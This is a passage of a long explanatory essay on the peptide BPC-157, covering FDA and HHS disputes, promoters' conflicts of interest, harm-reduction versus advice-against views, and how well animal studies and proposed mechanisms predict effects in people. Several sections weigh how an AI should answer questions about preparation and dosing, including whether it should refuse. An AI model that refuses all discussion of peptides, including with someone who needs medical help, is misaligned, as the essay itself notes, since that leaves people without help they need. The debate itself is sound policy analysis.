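Kennedy told the podcaster Joe Rogan in February 2026 that the FDA had acted illegally when it restricted the peptides in 2023. He said the agency needed a safety signal, meaning reports of harm that point to a drug, and was not allowed to consider whether the peptides worked. Three former FDA officials told ProPublica that this was wrong. The rules require the agency to assess both safety and effectiveness, and it had documented safety concerns. In studies of six of the restricted peptides, none of them BPC-157, participants had suffered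 adverse events, including deaths, though nobody proved that the peptides caused them.

HHS used much the same reasoning as Kennedy when it answered the FDA's reviewers in an appendix to the October policy. In passages Gounder quotes, HHS wrote that the concerns about TB-500 "are inferential rather than observed", that those about Semax are "mechanistic rather than observed", and that the conclusion on KPV reflects only "an absence of information".

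The distinction is real, since liver damage in trial patients is stronger evidence of danger than an argument that a drug might damage the liver, and a regulator who treated every conceivable harm as disqualifying would approve nothing. But Gounder's reply that harm is "observed" only after someone collects the data is hard to refute. A rule that counts only observed harms will favor whichever drug researchers have studied least. The FDA's reviewers could not have observed harm from TB-500, because there was no record of a patient receiving it in a study. Public Citizen notes that in 2023 the agency had likewise found no human exposure data for KPV.

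The reviewers also had grounds for their inferences. Injectable peptides as a class can provoke immune reactions, from harmless ones to anaphylactic shock, and impurities or poor storage can raise the risk. Supporters also rely on inference when they argue that BPC-157 should heal tendons because it makes blood vessels grow in rodents. A Polish review team pointed out that new blood vessels could also feed a tumor. Nobody has shown either effect in people. One can give such reasoning a little weight or none, but it is inconsistent to accept it for healing and reject it for cancer.

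HHS says it may revisit the policy if a safety signal arises, so data collected after sale is very important. Gounder notes that the policy sets no deadline for pharmacies to report serious side effects and does not cover milder ones. The policy will probably still produce better information than the gray market, where sellers have no duty to report. But calculating how common a side effect is also requires knowing how many people took the drug.

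### What the view would ask of an AI

An AI that followed this view would describe the preclinical work in more detail than a strict grader would. Asked about BPC-157 for a torn tendon, it would explain which injuries researchers gave the rats, how they delivered the peptide, what they measured and how large the effect was. It would add that Sikiric or his colleague Sven Seiwerth is a main author of the vast majority of the papers, but it would not say whether the user should take the peptide.

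An AI can withhold that verdict and still judge the evidence. Kennedy himself describes the FDA's job as doing the science and telling the public what it found. Its reviewers did so for BPC-157 and reported "insufficient clinical safety information". An answer that described the rat experiments at length but left out this finding would be a poor basis for an informed choice.

The AI would also note, beside each claim, whether the person making it profits. Undark found no disclosure of Sikiric's patents and companies in the papers of his that it reviewed. Brecka sells a BPC-157 nasal spray blend for $375. Lee treats paying patients with peptides, and Beattie took a job with a peptide seller after his first interview. The July committee vote needs a similar note, because *The perplexing promotion of peptides* (Schwitzer, 2026) quotes a *Washington Post* report that at least seven members had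 ties to peptide businesses and clinics. Drug companies also have an interest in keeping cheap competitors out. These interests don't make a claim false, but knowing about them helps a reader see which claims need independent support.

This approach suits people like the Reddit user, who spent a lot of time on the papers. Most people won't do that, and Victor Prisk, an orthopedic surgeon in Pittsburgh, told Undark that the libertarian ideal runs into trouble because patients actually hear misleading hype, some of it from doctors. An AI could help by reading the papers for them, but it could also make the problem worse, since a long account of healed rats is persuasive whatever caveat follows. The AI should therefore say how few people have been studied before it describes the rat results.

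Doses are harder to judge. Early users worked out their own by converting the amounts given to rodents. Researchers use similar conversions to choose a cautious starting dose for a supervised trial, but the conversions cannot show which dose heals a human tendon or how much is too much. Beattie chose the lowest dose he thought might work, and wondered how American compounding pharmacies choose theirs with so few human studies.

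## The views that an answer should advise against use, or help users lower the risk

Leaving the choice to the user works least well for doses, because there is no good human evidence about them. Two other views start from what people are likely to do after reading an answer. The first is that an AI should advise against taking BPC-157, and perhaps refuse to help anyone prepare it. The second is that it should accept that many people will take the drug whatever it says, and help them avoid the worst risks. The people who hold these views were mostly addressing patients, doctors and the public, so applying their arguments to an AI goes beyond what they said.

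### The case for advising against use

Public Citizen, a US consumer group, tells readers of its newsletter, *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, "Do Not Use" BPC-157, even if the FDA lets pharmacies compound it. In its *Consumer advisory* (2026), Medsafe, New Zealand's medicines regulator, tells people who already have unapproved peptides at home, "Do not use them." The cardiologist Eric Topol, a well-known critic of the peptide trend, takes the same view.

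Flynn McGuire, a chief medical resident at University of Utah Health, reviewed the literature on BPC-157 after noticing glowing references to it online. He and his co-authors concluded in their published review that doctors should approach it cautiously. In an email to Undark, he wrote that BPC-157 "should not be used by humans."

Many doctors go no further than McGuire's milder wording. The surgeons of the Arthroscopy Association say they "cannot recommend" BPC-157 but add that this does not mean dismissing its promise. Rachel Frank, a doctor interviewed by UCHealth, says the evidence doesn't let her confidently recommend a product, a dose or a route. These statements are accurate, but a patient can easily hear them as something doctors have to say about anything unapproved. Defenders of plain advice don't think the case for and against use is evenly balanced, but someone who asks an AI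 "should I take this?" and gets a careful list of uncertainties may come away thinking it is.

The case for plain advice depends on weighing benefits against harms as well as on the certainty rating. Nobody has shown that BPC-157 benefits tendons, and its safety has barely been studied. Public Citizen's researcher points out in Zeldes, *Testimony Before the Food and Drug Administration's Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee*, that the five studies of safety in people had between two and 26 participants each and lasted no longer than two weeks. None tested injection under the skin, so no study covers someone who injects the drug that way for two months. That person also pays for the drug, risks an infection, and usually can't tell what is in the vial.

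Waiting is also easier to reverse than use. A runner who waits can still take BPC-157 in three years if a trial succeeds, but a serious injury from a bad vial may be permanent. This argument is weaker for people with disabling pain and no other treatment.

Advice against use requires only that the chance of benefit be too small or too uncertain to justify the risk. Critics sometimes claim more than this. *RFK Jr. and the Perils of Peptides* (Washington Monthly, 2026) argues that without clinical proof of efficacy "there will only be the risk of harm", which mistakenly treats an unproven benefit as no benefit. Robert Steinbrook of Public Citizen gives one reason to think the chance of benefit is small. If convincing data on the restricted peptides existed, he says, "the findings would already be widely known." This argument has some force for BPC-157, because companies ran trials years ago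 and had a strong commercial reason to publicize a clear success.

### Declining questions about preparation and dose

A stricter version of this view is that an AI should decline to explain how to prepare BPC-157 or how much to take. The main argument is that such help makes the drug look more respectable than it is. In *Unapproved peptide therapies and dermatologic care*, Zieneldien, Ma and Grant-Kels (2026) warn that a doctor who agrees to inject peptides a patient bought online "may impart medical legitimacy" to a substance whose identity, purity and long-term effects are unknown.

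When an AI writes a protocol with units, a schedule and a storage temperature, it can look like something from a clinic, even if every figure came from a forum. The review *Unregulated Peptide Use in the Age of Biohacking* raises the concern that readers may mistake technical language in sellers' and influencers' material for clinical authority. That concern applies at least as well to a chatbot's answers. For *$200 got me a vial of peptides in minutes*, a New Zealand investigation, Madden-Smith interviewed a woman who had asked a chatbot to write her an injection protocol and who said it was "literally like having a doctor in your phone."

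Another argument is that an AI's instructions may lead people to inject a peptide they would otherwise have left unused. Gray-market peptides usually arrive as a powder that the buyer has to mix, and the seller may not explain how. Madden-Smith bought a vial sold as retatrutide, the experimental weight-loss drug, and got no information about how many doses it held or how to prepare them. For a person who has never injected anything, not knowing how is one of the last obstacles, and an AI may remove it by supplying the missing steps and patiently answering each follow-up question.

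The same instructions are on TikTok, which weakens the practical argument but not the one about legitimacy. People expect an influencer with a discount code to be selling something, and they may be less suspicious of an AI.

This stricter rule makes sense only if it is narrow. Someone with a hot, swollen injection site needs to be told to see a doctor, and an AI that refuses to discuss peptides at all would fail them. In its advisory, Medsafe still tells people to seek medical advice at once if they have injected an unapproved product and feel unwell, and it refers them to drug-checking and needle-exchange services to dispose of vials and needles.

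### The case for lowering the risk

Tim Piatkowski, a researcher at the University of Queensland, took BPC-157 himself more than 15 years ago and now advises people who use peptides and steroids. He told Madden-Smith that when a 19-year-old tells a doctor he is injecting peptides and asks for help, the doctor commonly says to stop, "and then that's the end of the conversation." The young man still has the peptides, and he has learned not to mention them again.

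Piatkowski's alternative is harm reduction, which means lowering the risks of drug use among people who will not stop. Emily Hughes of the NZ Drug Foundation, a charity that runs drug-checking clinics, defends it on the same grounds. She told Madden-Smith that people will keep using these substances whatever the law says, and that shame only makes them less likely to seek help when something goes wrong. The American doctor Hillary Lin opens her guide, *Gray market peptides*, in a similar spirit: "I'm not here to tell you not to do it." Lin runs a longevity business, so she has a commercial reason not to put such readers off.

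The best support for helping users lower the risk is that advice against starting often comes too late. Sergey Terushkin, a bariatric surgeon quoted in MDLinx's *Everything doctors need to know about the 'peptide Wild West'*, says that most patients who raise peptides with him have already been taking them for weeks or longer. Many users also avoid the services that usually reach people who inject drugs. Piatkowski told the University of Queensland (2026) that peptide users don't see themselves as drug users and tend to deal with problems alone. Promoters encourage this self-image. Gary Brecka has told his podcast audience that peptides aren't drugs, a claim that Maxmen (2026) lists among her warning signs in *Four Red Flags and One Truth Amid the Peptide Hype*.

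Turnock and Lazuras (2026), in *Experimental peptides, GLP‐1s and polypharmacy*, add that people who use ready-filled injector pens or oral products may never visit a needle program, and that social media may be their only source of information. Piatkowski and Cornell (2026), in *What are peptides and why am I hearing so much about them*, want reliable information to reach people through the platforms where sellers promote the products. They weren't writing about chatbots, but an AI that people already ask about injections is an obvious place to provide that information.

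The case for harm reduction assumes that people will use the substance anyway. That fits the people Terushkin sees, who have already started, but an AI also hears from people who are only curious, and some of them would drop the idea if the answer gave them a good reason to. Advice on safer injection can only lower the risk for a committed user, but it might raise it for someone undecided. An AI therefore needs to ask which kind of user it is talking to before it gives harm reduction advice.

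### What harm reduction offers a peptide user

Sterile equipment is the most familiar part of lowering the risk. Needle exchanges in New Zealand give it out free and answer questions about injecting. Rhys Ponton, a pharmacy researcher quoted in Science Media Centre's *What's the hype with peptides and are they safe* (2026), says people who inject heroin have heard about safe practice for decades, while many peptide users have never injected before. They may not know that two people who draw from one vial can infect each other even with separate needles.

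However, clean needles don't make a contaminated vial safe, and they don't help people who use a spray. Dylan Meetze, whom Maxmen interviewed, felt terrible after spraying BPC-157 up his nose for three days and had fatigue and anxiety for months. Nobody knows whether the drug caused his symptoms.

Advice about warning signs covers more of the danger. Redness, heat, swelling or pus at an injection site may mean an infection, dark urine and yellow skin may mean a liver problem, and fever, confusion or trouble breathing means the person needs emergency care. In *Toxicity linked to unapproved peptide product labelled Retatrutide* (2026), the Victorian Department of Health in Australia reported six cases of acute liver toxicity, possibly from a contaminant, and strongly advised people not to use any unapproved peptide. The Alcohol and Drug Foundation (2026), which counted seven cases by August,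 gave its own warnings, then advice on reducing the risk. Readers of either page who know the signs may stop using the product and get help sooner.

An AI is well placed to ask what else the person takes. Turnock and Lazuras describe vials and pens that contain three or four peptides, which some people combine with weight-loss drugs, so they take five or more compounds with unknown interactions. They think most of the harm among people who use enhancement drugs probably occurs when they mix drugs. Some risks are foreseeable. Gupta (2026), in *Peptides and the wellness "Wild West"*, advises doctors to think about a drug's mechanism, and gives the example of a patient on insulin who takes a peptide that affects growth hormone.

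Gupta also recommends that the doctor ask, "What are you hoping this will achieve?" The answer often helps identify a better option. For example, a person who wants BPC-157 for a sore tendon may never have done a proper course of exercises. Zieneldien and colleagues say that part of the doctor's duty is to look for an approved alternative.

Piatkowski wants clinicians to supervise users, with blood tests and heart scans. Doctors know what to look for in steroid users but not in BPC-157 users, because no study has shown which organs BPC-157 might damage or how soon. A blood test could still catch a liver injury like those in Victoria, but a normal result would be little evidence of the drug's long-term safety, and a user could easily take it to mean the drug is safe.

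### What needle exchange and drug checking achieved

Supporters of harm reduction for peptides rely heavily on its record with other drugs. Needle exchanges began in response to HIV in the 1980s, and the evidence that they reduced infections is fairly good. Aspinall and colleagues (2014), in *Are needle and syringe programmes associated with a reduction in HIV transmission among people who inject drugs*, pooled 12 studies and estimated that people who used the programs had about a third fewer new HIV infections, although the confidence interval just included no effect. The reduction was 58 percent in the six better studies. The results for hepatitis C are less consistent. A Cochrane review by Platt and colleagues (2017) found a reduction of about three quarters in Europe where programs gave out plenty of equipment, but no clear effect across all regions.

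These are observational studies, and people who choose to visit a needle exchange may be more careful in other ways. But the mechanism is simple and well understood, since a needle that nobody else has used can't pass on another person's virus. A 2004 World Health Organization review found no convincing evidence of major unintended harms, though critics had feared that free needles would draw more people into injecting.

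How far this applies to peptides is much less certain. Most of the measured benefit came from people no longer sharing needles, and someone who injects BPC-157 alone may never have shared one. For that person, the greater risks are bacteria, a bad product and the drug itself. The finding about unintended harms is also only indirect evidence, because it comes largely from people who were already injecting, not from gym-goers deciding whether to start.

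The closest precedent is work with people who use steroids. For *Making 'safer injecting' matter*, Piatkowski, Kill and colleagues (2025) held interviews and focus groups with 30 people who inject enhancement drugs. They argue that standard advice concentrates on blood-borne viruses and overlooks this group's health goals. The study can help services write advice that these people will read, but it didn't measure whether anyone had fewer infections afterward.

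Drug checking lets people find out what they have bought before they take it. In New Zealand, where it is legal, nearly one in five drugs the NZ Drug Foundation checked in 2023 were not what the owner expected (Scoop, *1 In 5 Drugs Not As Expected*, 2024). *Drug checking services for people who use drugs* (Maghsoudi and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 90 studies and found that an unexpected result often changes what people plan to do, or say they did. There is much less evidence on whether drug checking keeps people out of hospital.

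Drug checking mostly doesn't work for peptides yet. When Madden-Smith took her vial to the Drug Foundation, its deputy executive director, Ben Birks Ang, shone infrared light through the powder, and a computer compared the result with a library of known substances. He couldn't tell whether the powder contained a peptide. The seller had sent her a certificate that listed the purity as 99.725 percent, but it was six months old and nothing tied it to her vial.

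Hughes told Madden-Smith that testing is still worthwhile because the machines can detect fentanyl, heavy metals or bacteria. But the foundation's own guide to peptides, on its website The Level, lists heavy metals and bacteria among the things that drug checking cannot identify. An AI should follow the guide, because a user who hears "get it checked" may take a clear result as proof that the vial is clean. Checking can still put the user in touch with someone who knows about injecting. New Zealand law requires the service to have a personal conversation about risk with each client (Helm, 2026, *Drug checking in Aotearoa New Zealand*).

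### When someone asks for a dose

Suppose a user has a vial of BPC-157 and some sterile water, and asks how much to inject. An ordinary dose recommendation relies on trials showing how much of a drug has a useful effect and how much begins to cause harm. It also assumes that the product contains what the label says. For a gray-market vial of BPC-157, there are no such trials and no assurance that the label is accurate. Public Citizen notes that researchers have not even established a dose-response relationship, in which the effect changes with the amount. Ponton, who describes himself as a harm reduction specialist, says the data to support dosing of these products "simply does not exist."

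A precise dose would imply knowledge that nobody has. An AI could add a warning, but the user can do little with it and could still take the stated dose. Attributing the dose to other users ("people commonly report taking this much") is more honest about its source, but it still gives the user a target, and repeating a guess on forums doesn't make it more accurate. The Level warns that dose advice for these products comes from community reports, and that AI dosing calculators can't account for a vial whose contents differ from its label.

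A strict answer would say, "Nobody has established a dose of BPC-157 for people, so I can't give you one, and I'd advise you not to inject it." It would decline to explain how to mix it, say how to dispose of the vial, and offer to talk about the injury.

A harm reduction answer could begin with the same fact and then continue: "The figures on forums and in calculators are guesses. Have you already started, and are you taking anything else?" Depending on the reply, it would then cover warning signs, sterile equipment and a doctor who could monitor the person. It wouldn't need to give a dose either. The Level, written for people who have decided to use peptides, gives none.

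The Level suggests starting with a smaller amount and waiting several weeks before taking more. This is sensible for side effects that grow with the dose, but there is no established dose, so the reader can only judge "smaller" against the forum figure. Even a small amount can cause an allergic reaction or carry bacteria.

The two views disagree most sharply about whether an AI should help calculate doses. Piatkowski hears from people who were told to "use ten" of a product and ask, "ten what?" Confusing milligrams with micrograms produces a thousandfold error, and mixing the product with too little water makes every injection stronger than intended. A harm reducer can argue that checking the calculation could prevent a dangerous mistake without recommending anything. The opposing argument is that the calculation requires a target dose, so the AI would be turning a guess from a forum into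 exact instructions for an injection.

The second argument is stronger for a person who hasn't started. For someone already injecting, a bare refusal does nothing to reduce the risk of a large dosing error. An AI can warn that people often mix up units, that the resulting errors can be enormous, and that the person should not inject while unsure. It can also respond to an extreme amount without naming a normal one. Ryan Beattie, the former rugby player, told Undark that he had seen people post about taking "silly, silly amounts" of BPC-157. If a user mentioned such an amount, an AI could say that it is far above what other users report, that nobody knows what it does to the body, and that the person should stop and call a doctor.

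The calculation is better left to someone who can see the vial and the syringe, such as a needle exchange worker in New Zealand. Harm reducers object that a refusal leaves people to work it out alone, and that objection is much harder to answer where no such service exists or where it turns peptide users away.

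## How well animal results and mechanisms predict effects in people

People who grade evidence strictly, supporters of access and doctors who advise against BPC-157 are mostly arguing about the same rat experiments. They first disagree about how much those experiments can tell us about people. Researchers have measured how well animal results predict human results for other treatments, so an AI can give relevant figures to a user who asks for odds, provided it keeps track of what each figure measures.

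### How often treatments get from animals to patients

*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest count of how far treatments tested in animals progress in people. It draws on 122 systematic reviews that compared animal and human research on 54 diseases. For 281 of the treatments, at least ten years had passed since the first animal experiment. Of those, 50 percent had reached some kind of study in people, 40 percent had reached a randomized trial, and 5 percent had won approval. Each percentage is a translation rate, the share of treatments tested in animals that reach a given stage in people.

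The 5 percent approval rate is an average across very different fields. Among 166 treatments for diseases of the circulation, including stroke, the rate was 1 percent. Among musculoskeletal treatments, the group most relevant to a torn tendon, it was 15 percent, but that was two treatments out of 13, far too few to estimate the odds for BPC-157. The sample probably also makes animal research look more predictive than it is, because reviewers tend to write about how animal results carry over to people in fields where a treatment has already reached patients.

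Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026), in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, studied only sudden injuries, such as burns and spinal cord damage. They found 1,257 experiments on small animals, published between 1990 and 2010, and one in five had led to a clinical trial. Of the 83 drugs whose outcomes they could classify, three had been approved as new drugs for the injury treated in the animals, a rate of 3.6 percent (confidence interval 1.2 to 10.1 percent). All 83 had already reached human testing, so the rate for all drugs that seemed promising in animals would be lower. Another 29 were approved for some other purpose. The team rightly did not count those as successes for the animal experiments, since minocycline's approval as an antibiotic, for example, is not evidence that it repairs the spinal cord.

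People often say that 90 percent of drugs that work in animals fail in people, as Phillips does in *What do we know about 'research only' peptides?* (Beattie, 2026). That figure usually comes from drugs that had already entered clinical trials. In *Six decades of evidence*, Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026) report that between 80 and 91 percent of such drugs have failed since the 1960s. Their count excludes drugs that healed rats but were never tested in people. They attribute about 77 percent of the reported failures to biology, mainly drugs that did not work or did harm, and the rest to business decisions. Several of the researchers belong to organizations that oppose animal experiments, but the team concede that they did not measure how many failures came from differences between species.

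### High agreement and few approvals

Ineichen and colleagues also reported 86 percent agreement between positive results in animals and in people. This figure and the 5 percent approval rate measure different things, but a seller could quote the first as if it refuted the second.

The 86 percent figure covers 62 treatments, each with at least five published animal studies. For each treatment, the team divided the share of human studies with a positive result by the share of animal studies with one, then averaged the ratios. The figure is therefore not the share of treatments for which the animal results matched the human ones. Suppose one drug succeeds in all of its animal studies and half of its human studies, and another does the reverse. Their ratios, 0.5 and 2, cancel out to perfect agreement, although the animal studies were a poor guide to both drugs.

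A comparison of this kind also leaves out every treatment that nobody tried in people. Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues (2019), in *Animal to human translation*, describe an earlier analysis of 101 articles that each announced a promising new treatment based on animal data. Researchers tested 16 of the treatments in clinical trials and got positive results for 12. That is 75 percent of the treatments tested, but only 12 percent of those announced.

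A human study can count as positive on weak evidence. Ineichen and colleagues included pilot studies and case series, and accepted each study's own conclusion about whether the treatment had worked. By that standard, the knee study of BPC-157 would count as a success even though it had no comparison group. Positive results were less common in studies with stricter methods, falling from 79 percent of the animal studies to 62 percent of all human studies and 50 percent of the randomized trials.

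Approval takes more than a positive trial. In *The 5% Problem*, Sueur (2026) argues for replacing animal testing but warns against reading the 5 percent approval rate as a measure of how often animal results mislead, because treatments also fail for lack of money or because of badly designed trials. Supporters of BPC-157 can fairly make the same point. The time that has passed counts slightly against them, because Sikiric was applying for patents by 1989, and the approved treatments in Ineichen's sample took a median of 10 years and at most 34 from the first animal study to approval. This is a weak argument, though, since the sample includes only 14 approved treatments.

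### Why so many animal results are positive

Stroke research has the most discouraging record. Of 835 candidate drugs, 503 appeared to work in animals, but only one of those worked well enough in people (Hirst, Howick and colleagues, 2014, *The Need for Randomization in Animal Trials*).

Animal results can fail to predict effects in people partly because of how researchers run the experiments. A researcher who knows which rats got the drug may score them too favorably, or may put the livelier rats in the treated group when choosing the groups by hand. Blinding and randomization prevent this, but Hirst and colleagues found that only 35 percent of the animal studies in their sample reported blinded assessment and 29 percent reported randomization.

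It is less clear how much a lack of randomization or blinding inflates the results. In *Inhibition of the Nogo-pathway in experimental spinal cord injury*, a meta-analysis of animal studies, effects were 37 percent smaller in studies that reported randomization. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* cites an analysis of multiple sclerosis experiments in which a lack of randomization doubled the average effect and a lack of blinding raised it by about 40 percent. But when Hirst and colleagues pooled reviews from many fields, randomization reduced the effect by only 0.07 standard deviations. Blinding made no clear difference overall, although it reduced effects on behavior, where scoring takes more judgment. So these flaws can badly distort the research on a particular topic, but they probably don't explain most of the cases where animal results fail to hold up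 in people.

Small samples also make animal results less reliable. With six rats in a group, only a large difference will look statistically significant, so published experiments tend to be those where chance exaggerated the effect. The spinal cord analysis found inflated effects in studies with fewer than eight treated animals. Researchers could avoid this by calculating beforehand how many animals they need, but *From a mouse* found that none of 427 studies of Alzheimer's treatments in mice reported doing so. Small samples can also hide good treatments. *Evaluating the applicability of replication success metrics in animal-to-human translation* found in simulations that small samples lowered the chance of recognizing an effect that does carry over to people.

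Experiments with disappointing results often stay unpublished. A review of cell therapy for poor blood flow in the legs, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the effect of bone marrow-derived cell therapies*, estimated that nearly a quarter of the animal evidence was missing. In the spinal cord analysis, adjusting for missing studies cut the average improvement from 18.7 to 8.8 percent. Both estimates come from a method that infers missing studies from lopsidedness in the published results. The method is unreliable when the studies differ a lot.

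Some results don't hold up even when the experiment is repeated in the same species, where differences between rats and people play no part. *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, 2026) reports repeats of 45 published experiments on cells or rodents. Between 20 and 44 percent replicated, depending on the criterion, and 41 of the 45 effects were smaller than in the original experiments. The effects shrank most in a rodent test of anxiety. Some repeats had less statistical power than planned, which makes the replication rates hard to interpret.

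Even a perfectly run animal experiment can fail to predict what happens in patients. *Can Animal Models of Disease Reliably Inform Human Studies?* lists common reasons, including the use of young, healthy animals, groups of a single sex, and treatment that begins earlier than it could in a clinic. *Instruments for Assessing Risk of Bias and Other Methodological Criteria* reports that stroke studies overstated the benefit by more than 10 percent when they used healthy animals instead of animals with other illnesses. Similarly, cutting a young rat's healthy tendon and treating it the same day does not reproduce the condition of a 50-year-old runner's tendon, which may have been wearing down for years.

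Animal doses can't be converted to human doses by weight alone. Small animals clear most drugs faster, so the FDA's standard conversion for choosing a first human dose adjusts for body surface area. A mouse dose of 20 milligrams per kilogram becomes about 114 milligrams for a 70-kilogram person, whereas multiplying by weight gives 1,400. Neither dose is known to work in people. Researchers frequently don't know how the effect varies with dose even in the animals. In *A meta-analysis of threats to valid clinical inference in preclinical research*, which covered the cancer drug sunitinib, only 6 percent of experiments tried three or more doses.

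Sueur argues that because effects shrink when researchers use better methods, the main fault must lie in the animal models and not in careless work. That doesn't follow, because effects would also shrink if better methods were removing false positives, and the remaining positive results might then predict human outcomes better than before.

### What another positive study adds

Supporters of BPC-157 often point to how many favorable studies there are. A made-up example shows how much that number should count for.

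Suppose a peptide has a 10 percent chance of working in people before anyone has tried it on an animal. Suppose also that an animal experiment comes out positive 90 percent of the time if the peptide works in people, and 60 percent of the time if it doesn't. These numbers are illustrative, but the 60 percent is plausible, because the same share of candidate stroke drugs appeared to work in animals, though nearly all the candidates were no use to patients.

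Out of 1,000 such peptides, 100 work, and 90 of those succeed in animals. Of the 900 that don't work, 540 also succeed in animals. Only 90 of the 630 peptides that succeed in animals therefore work, so one positive experiment raises the chance that a peptide works from 10 percent to about 14 percent.

Each further independent success multiplies the odds by 1.5, which is 90 divided by 60. Three successes turn odds of 1 to 9 into 3.4 to 9, or about 27 percent, and ten would bring the chance above 85 percent. We can't apply this multiplication to the couple of hundred favorable papers on BPC-157, which would make success a virtual certainty, because their results aren't all independent. Suppose three experiments come from one laboratory, where the person scoring the rats knows which ones had the peptide. If biased scoring produced the first positive result, it will very likely produce the second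 and third as well, whether or not the peptide works. The later results then add almost no evidence, and the chance stays near 14 percent.

| Animal evidence (illustrative numbers) | Chance that the peptide works in people |
|---|---|
| None yet | 10% |
| One positive experiment | 14% |
| Three positive experiments, independent | 27% |
| Three positive experiments that share one error | About 14% |
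| One positive experiment of a stricter kind, with 20% false positives instead of 60% | 33% |
| One negative experiment | 3% |

On these assumptions, one strict experiment is worth more than three ordinary ones. A negative result is also very informative, but it is the least likely to be published.

There is good evidence that individual laboratories introduce their own errors into results. *A systematic assessment of preclinical multilaboratory studies* (Hunniford, Grudniewicz and colleagues, 2023) compared animal experiments run jointly by several laboratories with 100 single-laboratory studies of the same treatments. The single-laboratory studies found larger effects in 13 of 14 comparisons. *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples* used published data to simulate both kinds of study. Adding animals within one laboratory did not make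 the estimates more accurate, but spreading the work over two to four laboratories did. This matters for BPC-157 because one group in Zagreb produced most of the research on it.

Favorable rat studies should therefore raise one's estimate of the chance that a substance works in people, as the supporters say, but the rise is small and soon levels off, as the graders say. An AI can tell a user both things. It shouldn't offer 14 or 27 percent as the chance that BPC-157 works, because nobody knows how likely it was to work before the experiments or how often those experiments give misleading results.

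Animal evidence of safety needs the same treatment. *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* (Liu and Fan, 2026) cites an industry analysis of 182 drugs in which a clean result in animals was followed by a clean result in people 86 percent of the time. Filipova and colleagues give other figures from the same analysis, which imply that about 80 percent would have been clean in people anyway, so a clean animal result raised the chance by about six percentage points. Slow or rare harms are even harder to predict. Another study that Filipova and colleagues cite found that animal tests had detected only 19 percent of the serious reactions that emerged after drugs went on sale.

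### Mechanisms as evidence

Promoters of BPC-157 usually offer an explanation of how it works alongside the rat studies. According to Scientific American's *Peptides promise longevity and healing. Does the science back them up?*, they say it stimulates pathways involved in blood vessel formation, cell growth, muscle repair and inflammation. Philosophers of medicine disagree about how much weight to give this kind of explanation.

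In their influential paper *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007), Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that to establish that one thing causes another, scientists need evidence that the outcome changes with the supposed cause and evidence of a mechanism connecting the two. People apply something like this rule in extreme cases. In 2001 the Israeli doctor Leonard Leibovici published a randomized trial in which patients with bloodstream infections had shorter fevers and hospital stays if someone prayed for them, even though the prayers came years after they had left the hospital. Hardly anyone concluded that prayer works backward in time, because there was no conceivable mechanism and chance was a better explanation.

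Jeremy Howick, a co-author of the Hirst review, cautioned in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning in Health Care Decision Making* (2011) that accounts of mechanisms usually have gaps and that the body often responds in ways nobody predicted from its parts. The standard example is the heart drugs encainide and flecainide. They suppress extra heartbeats, which are a sign of higher risk of sudden death after a heart attack, so doctors prescribed them to prevent deaths. In a later placebo-controlled trial, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

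Howick accepts mechanistic reasoning as evidence if it covers every step from treatment to outcome and accounts for the body's complexity. This standard is hard to meet. If a treatment depends on four steps and each has a 70 percent chance of holding in people, the chance that all four hold is about 24 percent.

These philosophers mainly disagree about whether good trials are enough without evidence of a mechanism. Their disagreement makes little difference to BPC-157, which lacks such trials. Russo and Williamson ask for both kinds of evidence, so a seller who can point only to a pathway has no stronger case under their view than under Howick's.

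Blood vessel growth is a particularly poor reason for optimism, because the growth that might help a tendon might also help a tumor. There is some evidence for both possibilities in people. The cancer drug bevacizumab works by blocking vessel growth, and its label warns that it can interfere with wound healing. It isn't clear that more vessels are better for tendons. Chronically painful Achilles tendons often contain extra vessels, and some doctors have injected a chemical to close them, with mixed results in small trials. In TAMARIS, a 2011 trial of 525 patients with severely blocked leg arteries, a gene therapy meant to make vessels grow was no better than a placebo at preventing amputations or deaths.

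Entwistle and colleagues describe how a growth signal that works can also cause harm. One of their three successes is rhBMP-2, a protein that makes bone grow. Thirteen industry-sponsored trials, with 780 patients, had reported no adverse events. Independent reviewers later found many, and one analysis put the risk of cancer at more than three times the usual level, though large later studies contradict that.

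### Why a mechanism is so persuasive

Mechanisms can also appeal to readers for reasons unrelated to their value as evidence. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people short explanations of psychological findings, some sound and some that only restated the finding. Half included a sentence about the brain that explained nothing. Ordinary adults and students taking a neuroscience course found the explanations more satisfying with that sentence, especially the bad ones, but neuroscientists did not.

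Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor (2016) found in *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure* that the effect extends beyond neuroscience. People preferred explanations with irrelevant details from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological. A user who asks about tendons and reads about nitric oxide and growth factor receptors is in much the same position, although these experiments did not test health advice.

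Scientific-looking details don't always make a claim more convincing. An earlier study had reported that a trivial chart made people more likely to believe in a drug. Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen repeated the experiment four times for *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (2018), and the chart made the text no more persuasive. Still, the evidence that explanations make claims more convincing is good enough to affect how an AI should write. A sentence on BPC-157's proposed pathways may raise a reader's confidence by more than it should, so the answer can often leave it out. If included, it should come after the human evidence, with a plain statement that nobody has confirmed the pathway in people.

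### Resveratrol and retatrutide

Resveratrol, a compound in the skin of red grapes, had stronger early support than BPC-157. In 2003 researchers reported that it lengthened the life of yeast by up to 70 percent, apparently by activating proteins called sirtuins. In 2006 Joseph Baur, Kevin Pearson and colleagues found that it cut the risk of death by 31 percent in middle-aged mice on a high-fat diet. In 2008 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline paid $720 million for Sirtris, which was developing drugs to activate sirtuins.

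The mechanism soon came into doubt. In 2010, scientists at Pfizer reported that resveratrol seemed to activate the sirtuin only when the test molecule carried the fluorescent tag the original researchers had used for their measurements. Later experiments also found activation with some natural molecules, so the question remained open. The result in mice also applied less widely than headlines had suggested. When three collaborating laboratories gave resveratrol to genetically varied mice on a normal diet, the mice lived no longer than untreated ones.

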